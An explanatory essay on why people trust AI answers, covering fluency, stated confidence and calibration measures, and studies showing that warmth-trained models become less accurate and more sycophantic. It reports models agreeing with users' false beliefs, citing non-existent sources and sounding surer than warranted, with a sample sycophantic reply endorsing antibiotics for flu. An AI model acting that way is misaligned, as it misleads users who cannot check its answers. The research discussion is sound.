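Of the 54 easy statements, 42 (78%) are true, compared with 28 of the 46 hard ones (61%). A reader therefore has some reason to believe easy statements a little more readily.

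How easy a statement is to read seems to depend on whether people believe it rather than on whether it is true. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, and the same goes for correct and incorrect sums. But when they don't know whether a statement is true, the true ones are no easier to read than the false ones. A pharmacist might well stumble over the claim that ibuprofen and naproxen go well together, because she knows they don't. The woman with the bad back doesn't know that, so a true and a false answer could feel equally easy to her.

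### Learning to distrust ease

If people trust ease because they have learned that it goes with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this by asking people to judge statements that were obviously true or false, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and telling them after each answer whether they were right. For some participants, every true statement was in faint colors and every false one in clear colors. He then gave them statements whose truth they were unlikely to know, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback. These participants judged the faint statements true more often than the clear ones.

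They also applied the lesson to repetition and judged new statements true more often than repeated ones. That would suggest that people have a single feeling of ease and can't tell where it comes from. But when Silva and colleagues taught people that contrast was a sign of falsehood and then varied contrast and repetition together, the lesson did not carry over to repetition. In another experiment, they found it harder to reverse the link between repetition and truth than the link between contrast and truth, perhaps because one session can't easily undo a lifetime of hearing true things repeated.

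So a reader might learn to disregard an assistant's polish and still find its repeated claims more believable. But Unkelbach's participants learned because they were told every time whether they were right. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction usually gets no such feedback. People also don't seem to adjust just because more of what they read is false. Ye and colleagues found that the repetition effect was about the same regardless of what share of an experiment's statements was true.

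### When every sentence is well written

Until recently, good prose may have been a clue to accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished writing used to take education and editorial work, so readers could treat it as a rough sign of competence. An author who took care with her sentences had often taken care with her facts too. With language models, people can now produce polished writing without most of that education or work.

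Suppose a machine now writes all 100 statements in the made-up case and makes them all easy to read. An easy-to-read statement is then only 70% likely to be true, because 70 of the 100 are true. A reader who keeps the old rule will still think it is 78% likely, so she will expect 22 false statements when there are 30.

Her mistake looks smaller when the machine is more accurate. The old rule amounts to multiplying the odds that a statement is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 whenever it reads easily. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, and the rule raises them to 28.5 to 1, or about 97%. She is overconfident by less than two percentage points, but she expects 3.4 errors in 100 answers when there are 5, so she underestimates errors by about a third.

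She might be better informed than before. Suppose she accepts every easy statement and rejects every hard one. When people wrote the statements, she accepted 42 truths and 12 falsehoods and rejected 28 truths and 18 falsehoods, so she was right about 60 of the 100. Now every statement is easy, so she accepts them all and is right about 70. Her rule no longer helps her tell truths from falsehoods, but it also no longer makes her reject any truths. She has 28 more true beliefs and 18 more false ones, so she is worse off if a false belief does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a true one does good.

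The old rule may also fade by itself. Some psychologists think ease affects judgment mainly when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment in which people wrongly "recognised" invented but pronounceable words such as HENSION more often than real words, even though the real words were easier to read. This is probably because people expect a real word to be easy to read but are surprised when an invented one is. On this view, someone who reads assistants' answers all day would come to expect smooth prose and notice it less. Hansen and colleagues' result with colors fits this idea, but Aktepe and Heck couldn't reproduce that result.

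### What readers make of machine text

In 2023, Spitale and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, both informed and misinformed people better than human writers did. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes their study, in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries judged whether tweets were true or false. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognising false tweets by GPT-3. They were also better at recognising GPT-3's true tweets as true. They therefore accepted somewhat more of both kinds from GPT-3, as we would expect if its style made them readier to believe a statement. However, the difference for false tweets was small, and people still caught about nine in ten. GPT-3's tweets may also have differed from the human ones in content, so the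 difference may not come from style.

With longer texts, GPT-3 had no advantage. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* reports an experiment with articles from real propaganda campaigns. Among people who hadn't read an article, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3. These results suggest that most of the effect came from reading any argument for the claim, whether a person or GPT-3 wrote it.

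Zhang and colleagues tested newer and more polished text by giving 81 people short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate. Others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" or a molecule called "Theanine-B", but matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. When the summaries had no label, people rated the fabricated ones 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The difference was not significant, so there was no sign that people could tell them apart. One participant explained that the texts sounded "believable and well written", and another said that the wording and flow had guided their ratings.

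Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap", but every summary was fluent, so the experiment can't show that a less fluent fabrication would have fooled fewer people. The unlabeled summaries also differed in topic. The fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, and the accurate one was about quantum computing, which may sound less believable to someone who knows no physics. The safest conclusion is that fluent writing did not help these readers spot fabrications on subjects they didn't know.

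The ratings of fabricated and accurate text diverged when readers had other information to judge by. With a "Made with AI" banner, fabrications averaged 5.04 and accurate text 6.70. With a sidebar showing how many claims had support, the averages were 3.93 and 8.08. But the researchers made sure the sidebar was always right, which a real checking system would not be.

### Harder to read, by one measure

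Some measurements suggest that machine text is harder to read than all of this assumes, as they did for Claude's sentences in the quiz. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,498 fact-checking articles by professionals with articles on the same claims by GPT-4 and two other models from 2023. The models' articles were significantly harder to read on two standard readability formulas.

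But readers disagreed with the formulas. Zhou and colleagues showed 99 people pairs of articles of similar length without telling them that a model had written one of each pair. In 62% of the 495 comparisons, people thought the model's article used clearer language, and in 62% they found it more persuasive. They said the models' articles put the main point first, left out unnecessary detail and kept a calm, neutral tone, while some of the human articles seemed scattered or angry.

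The formulas miss most of this. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the two, estimates the school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula would give an article the same grade if someone shuffled its sentences. It also counts "ibuprofen" as a hard word because it has four syllables, even for someone who takes the drug every day. Still, other things being equal, people were more likely to call the model's article the clearer of the two when the formula scored it as easier.

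These results concern preferences, and Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate. They noticed that references to reputable sources made the models' articles seem professional, even though some were wrong or didn't exist. So part of what readers took for clarity and thoroughness may have been invented evidence, as with Claude's monastery register.

People also found AI-generated text easier to read in Czech, a language with much less training text than English. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants found the model's passage easier to read about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Without feedback, they correctly identified the human passage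 only 55.4% of the time, and they made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

Another group learned after each pair whether they had been right. They relied less on readability and identified the author 65.1% of the time. The task was about authorship, not truth, but the result resembles Unkelbach's. People had a rule about ease that no longer worked, and feedback led them to rely on it less, even though no one told them what to look for.

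### When clarity exposes a mistake

Clear writing can also help readers reject a false claim, because they have to understand an explanation before they can find the flaw in it. Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that a 20% discount followed by a 10% discount takes 30% off the price. It might explain that successive reductions are cumulative and so add up. Or it might explain that the first discount brings a £100 coat down to £80 and the second takes off another £10, leaving £70. The second explanation is easier to follow, and its error is easier to spot because the shopper can work out that 10% of £80 is £8, not £10.

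Clearer explanations helped people correct the AI's mistakes on LSAT questions, but the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* missed more mistakes as chatbot answers became more fluent. The two results may be compatible, because a reader can check an LSAT argument or the price of a coat from the text alone, while the naproxen reply contained no contradiction that clear prose could expose. The more fluent chatbot answers were also more plausible, so their content could explain the missed mistakes. Neither study varied only the clarity of the explanation while keeping the mistake the same.

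Some psychologists have proposed the opposite remedy of making people work harder. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes research by Adam Alter in which people who read questions in a hard-to-read font were more likely to reconsider their first answer and get it right. Later studies have cast doubt on this finding, and some of the benefit may come from unusual-looking text attracting attention. Even if the remedy worked, making every AI answer harder to read would also make the correct ones harder to understand.

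It is more useful for a developer to ask how an edit makes a text easier to read. Putting the steps of an argument in order helps a reader check it, while leaving out details she could check makes that harder, even though both edits make the text easier to read. Repeated rewriting can remove most of these details. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries through a chain of 100 calls to the model Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts. On average, about 9 of 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and hedges tended to disappear.

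Across several such experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. An assistant summarises a web page once, not a hundred times, so it should lose much less. The direction of the change is still a concern, because the library story reads more smoothly without the survey figures and the councilman's warning about overruns, while a reader who might have doubted the plan has less information to judge it by.

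## Confidence and accuracy

A reader who can't judge an answer by its prose may judge it by how sure it sounds. That should be a better guide, because a good adviser sounds sure only when she has reason to be. The firm tone of the "yes" about naproxen may have persuaded the woman, but it was evidence that the answer was right only if the assistant would have sounded less sure when it was less likely to be right.

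### Probability, statement and tone

People who call an assistant confident may mean the model's internal probability, the confidence it states, or the confidence a reader hears.

The internal probability comes from the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". A longer reply may make many claims, so Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead sampled several answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of those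 answers that didn't contradict it.

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "85%" or "probably". The model produces these words like any others, so they may not match its internal probability. How confident the answer seems to a reader depends on these words, but also on the answer's tone, its length and any doubts it leaves out. The model behind the naproxen reply might have given "yes" an internal probability of 60%, stated 90% if the woman had asked for a number, and left her feeling completely sure.

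### Calibration in ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it is 70% sure of, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

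ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number.

Suppose a model answers ten medical questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, and four of them are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other five, and three of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

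Another model also gets seven of the ten right but gives every answer 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, which is perfect, but readers can't use its confidence to tell which three answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1. If ties count as half, this model scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

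| How the model divides its confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 70% on all ten (seven right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 90% on seven answers (all right), 50% on three (all wrong) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.082 |

The model in the bottom row has by far the worst ECE, but most users would be best off with it. Once they noticed that the answers it gave 50% confidence tended to be wrong, they would know which ones to check. Users of the model that gives every answer 70% confidence could not tell which to check from its confidence, however long they used it.

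ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes. ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins, which the Brier score avoids.

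### Two financial advisers

Price and Stone named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments, and in the last two his confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought he was.

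Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that the two advisers always agreed on which direction a stock would move. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%. Both were right about 18 of 24 stocks, so the students mostly saw the bolder forecast come true.

The students' preference is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose the stock really has a 65% chance of rising. In 65 of 100 such cases it rises, and the adviser who said 80% was closer than the moderate one. In the other 35 he was further off, by enough to give him a worse Brier score overall (0.25 against about 0.23). Someone who counts how often each adviser came closer will prefer the overconfident one. She has to consider the size of the misses to see that the moderate one is better.

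### When errors come to light

Confidence can also reduce a person's credibility once they are found to have made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In one, which the British Psychological Society describes, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

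Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) followed this with two more experiments on opposing witnesses. They concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well a particular witness's confidence matches his accuracy. A mistake hurts a confident witness more than a less confident one because it shows that he can be confident when he is wrong.

Sah and colleagues tested this with money at stake and measured what people did as well as what they thought. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture gave a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and the participant could revise the guess. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, some advisers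 were always right and others always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

Among accurate advisers, participants rated the confident ones more credible than the hesitant ones (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale). Among inaccurate advisers the order reversed, with 2.23 for the confident ones and 2.84 for the hesitant ones. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion as

|final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|,

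which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, while confidence made no significant difference.

The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether they could find out how accurate the adviser was. When they could find out for free, the results were similar to those of the first study. When they got no feedback, confident advisers scored 0.93 for persuasion and hesitant ones 0.60, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

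A further group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect estimate earned two. Confident advisers were again more persuasive (0.77 against 0.54), and 35% of the people who had one bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser. Among people who never bought any, persuasiveness was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Among buyers, confidence had no effect on persuasion, though people who choose to buy feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

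An AI's confident manner can make people less likely to look for its errors, and it may also make them surer of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

### What listeners need to see

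To correct for an adviser's overconfidence, listeners must know how sure he was of a claim, learn whether it was right, and connect the two. The mock jurors and the people guessing weights could do all three, as could the quiz takers who saw Claude argue against an answer they already knew. The woman with the naproxen hears how sure the assistant sounds but may never learn that it was wrong.

Listeners also have to check enough answers to find a mistake. Sah and colleagues' inaccurate advisers were wrong five times out of five. But if an assistant sounds certain of everything and is right 95% of the time, someone who checks twenty of its answers has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no mistakes.

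The gap between confidence and accuracy may also have to be large. Price and Stone's students got feedback but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the students had no financial stake in accuracy and that a difference of 15 percentage points may have been too small to notice.

### Surer than the model

Readers may infer more confidence from a language model's answer than the model's internal probability supports. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. The 301 participants, all in the United States, judged 40 questions each.

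The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Most of that information didn't reach readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations, whose AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the measure of discrimination used for the quiz takers, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers.

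People also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard set.

In a further experiment, explanations began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a long version of typically 64 to 115 words. The opening words strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right. Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answer, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference too small to matter.

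Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgments in which the two matched, such as those where someone had read "I am not sure" about an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In these judgments, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

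But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help much because they had no better answer to replace it with.

### Sounding sure in four languages

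How often does a confident tone lead someone to accept a wrong answer? Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimated this by multiplying two rates:

overreliance risk = P(wrong | strongly worded) × P(reader relies | strongly worded)

To measure the first rate, the researchers gave three models 7,494 exam-style questions in each of five languages and prompted the models to say how sure they were. They counted how many answers with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were wrong. For the second, they showed bilingual people difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up themselves. Both rates were available for four languages.

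| Model and language | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded | Readers rely on strong wording | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19% | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, French | 24% | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, German | 22% | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 41% | 38% | 66% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, French | 63% | 63% | 55% | 34% |
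| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 77% | 77% | 62% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Japanese | 69% | 70% | 79% | 55% |

On average, a little over 9% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers would be wrong and accepted, compared with about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that doesn't officially support Japanese. In English, GPT-4o worded 42% of its answers strongly, so about 3% of all its English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and accepted.

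Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants saw only the opening words and had no answer to judge. In real use, readers would catch some errors that looked odd, which would lower the risk. But models rarely mention their confidence unless someone prompts them to, and people relied on plain answers, like the one the woman with the naproxen got, even more than on strongly worded ones.

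The Japanese results are a reason not to judge a model by how much it hedges. Most of the confidence markers GPT-4o used in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", which should make readers more careful. But the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and they gave it less weight.

### Why assurance has to vary

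Confidence is useful to a reader only if it varies with accuracy. When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, the chance of an error fell from 19% to 11%. When Llama-3.1-8B used it in German, the chance of an error didn't change. Yet the reliance rates in the table are the same for both models, because readers were responding to the phrases and couldn't know which model's strong wording indicated greater accuracy.

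When an assistant sounds sure of everything, its tone no longer helps anyone pick out the errors, as with Llama in German. This removes the main benefit of confidence, which depends on the tone varying. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone alone will still make the errors persuasive to people who can't check them.

An assistant that is right 99% of the time would be well calibrated on average if it sounded 99% sure of every answer, and it would be right to sound surer than a less accurate assistant. But its users would still not know which answer in a hundred to check.

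### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

Some recent models state useful probabilities when someone asks for them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions designed to expose overconfidence, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book is, or what color a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always saying "25%". The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest models tested.

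Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, which helps users of the best assistants more than those on cheap or free ones. But greater ability doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while about 82% of its answers were right. That 16-point gap is about the size of the one that Price and Stone's students did not penalize. Nearly all of the model's confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

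On a much harder task, a version of the same model could partly rank problems by its chance of solving them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give odds for each. It then attempted 87 of them. The AUC was 0.714, meaning that a conjecture it settled had received better odds than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

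The way researchers ask a model for its confidence also affects calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text was faithful to its source. A prompt with a clear scale for confidence improved calibration in both older and newer models, and the newer models' verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely.

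All these results concern numbers that a researcher requested. Ordinary users mostly read words, which are less reliable. Liu and Cohan tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" consistently. They counted a model as consistent if it used each phrase with roughly the same meaning every time, even if people use the phrase differently.

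The models fell short of even this standard. Suppose a researcher knew GPT-5's average confidence when it used a given phrase on one set of questions, and used that to estimate its confidence in a new sentence with the same phrase. Her estimate was off by about 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 on a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but like the other models it used different hedges at much the same level of internal confidence. So even after long experience with an assistant, a user can't easily tell how confident it is when it says "probably".

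### Does hedging waste correct answers?

Developers have some reason to worry that people won't rely on an assistant that admits doubt, even when it is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In Sah and colleagues' study, people without feedback followed hesitant advisers much less than confident ones, even when the hesitant ones were always right.

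Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging on medical questions. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers were either plain or expressed doubt, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but…"). First-person doubt made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and they got more answers right. General doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Perhaps people took "It's not clear" as a remark about the state of medicine rather than about the answer.

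Kim and colleagues put hedges on both right and wrong answers, so the hedges didn't show which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers, which they could do by following links to sources. Sah and colleagues' participants were also more willing to check a hesitant adviser. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

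Steyvers and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had only their own knowledge to rely on, and better-matched wording didn't improve their answers. To see why this matters, suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right. It sounds sure of 80, of which 78 are right, and hedges on the other 20, of which 12 are right. A user who accepts every answer gets 90 right. If she looks up the 20 hedged answers and gets 18 of them right, she gets 96 in total. If she relies on her own hunches for those 20 and gets only 8 right, she gets 86. Hedging improves her results only if her alternative is right more than 60% of the time, the assistant's own accuracy on the hedged answers.

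If the assistant scattered the same 20 hedges at random, about 18 of the hedged answers would be right, and she would need an alternative that was right more than 90% of the time. The objection is therefore strongest against assistants that hedge everything, for instance by ending every reply with advice to see a doctor. Like sounding equally sure of every answer, this doesn't help users find the errors, and it makes them less likely to act on good advice.

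That argument is much weaker when an assistant expresses more doubt about answers that are less likely to be right. Kim and colleagues cite a music recommender experiment by Radensky and colleagues, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people may still have relied on the recommender too little. An assistant can also direct people to a better source. If the one that told the woman "yes" had been unsure, it could have sent her to a pharmacist, who would very probably have given her the right answer.

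## Warmth, flattery and agreement

Sending the woman to a pharmacist would have meant not giving her the "yes" she hoped for. People who want to be kind often find that hard, and language models learn to write from people. So training an assistant to be warm might make it worse at telling users they are wrong. Its warmth might also make users more likely to believe it.

People use "warm" for several kinds of reply that don't always go together. Suppose a father writes that he feels useless because his six-year-old son has had flu for three days. He is about to give the boy antibiotics left over from an ear infection, because he thinks they will kill the virus. Antibiotics act on bacteria, so they do nothing against flu, and they can have side effects. An assistant could answer him in any of these ways.

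| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm | I'm really glad you wrote. I hope he feels better soon, and I'm here if you need anything. |
| Empathetic | Three nights with a sick child would wear anyone out. It makes sense that you feel useless when nothing you try seems to help him. |
| Flattering | You obviously know a lot about medicine, and few fathers would think this so carefully through. |
| Sycophantic | Yes, the antibiotics should clear the virus. Go ahead. |
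| Warm and correct | Three nights of this would wear anyone out, and I can see how much you want to do something for him. The antibiotics won't help, though, because flu is a virus and they only work on bacteria. Give him plenty to drink, and call a doctor if he gets worse or has trouble breathing. |

Empathy is narrower than warmth because it responds to what a specific person seems to feel. The warm reply would suit almost any message, but the empathetic one only makes sense for a tired parent. Flattery is praise that the person hasn't earned. Sycophancy can occur without kind words, as the curt "Go ahead" shows.

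The warm and empathetic replies contain nothing false about flu, but they don't correct the father's mistake, and he may take that as agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The paper also points out that a reply can contradict a user's words and still be sycophantic. If someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong, "You did what's right for you" disagrees with her but still tells her what she wants to hear.

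Correcting the mistake doesn't make the last reply in the table less sympathetic. So if warm assistants make more errors, the cause is probably how developers make them warm.

### Five models, made warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed almost nothing but the tone of the models' training examples. They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, and they checked a random sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which was the smallest, and GPT-4o, the best known.

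Nobody rated the models' answers during this training, so raters' preference for pleasant answers can't have caused any new errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured the change in tone by how much more probable a text was after words such as "The friend said" than after "The stranger said", as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

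The models then answered questions from four standard tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions to test whether what the user disclosed affected the gap between the warm and original models. In one example, the user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

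| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 pp |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 pp |
| Any emotion | 8.9 pp |
| Sadness | 11.9 pp |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 pp |
| A wrong belief | 11 pp |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 pp |

The original models also made more errors when users stated a wrong belief, so warmth added to an existing weakness. The father's message meets both conditions that widened the gap, since he is unhappy and has already decided on the wrong answer. A developer who tested the model only with plain exam questions would underestimate how often it would mislead the father.

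### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions without any added sentence, in both the preprint and the final version in *Nature*. The article's abstract gives a much higher figure, 10 to 30 points, which summaries of the study tend to repeat.

That average comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how training changed the odds of a wrong answer. The coefficient for warmth was 0.4266, so training multiplied the odds by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. A model that gets 20% of its answers wrong has odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.53 gives 0.38, an error rate of about 28%. The same multiplier would raise an error rate of 4% to 6%, or 35% to 45%.

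If training multiplies the odds of an error by r, the largest possible rise in the error rate, whatever the starting point, is

(√r − 1)/(√r + 1).

For r = 1.53, the largest possible rise is about 10.6 points, so an effect of average size can't produce a rise of 20 or 30 points from any starting rate. The higher figures must come from particular models, tasks or conditions where warmth had a much larger effect, presumably including some where the user stated a wrong belief. The 7.43 figure is the better guide to warmth's effect on an ordinary question.

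### Was it the warmth or the training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the exam. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

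In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reply that a control should leave the tone unchanged. They suspect that training on the shared ChatGPT conversations, whatever their tone, might make a model worse at these tests, because long chats differ from single factual questions.

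They took 15,870 conversations from the same collection and made several versions. In one, they kept ChatGPT's original replies. In another, they had the replies rewritten using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions for warmth. They trained three small models on each version. Below are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly on three question sets that both teams used.

| Model and test | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
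|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

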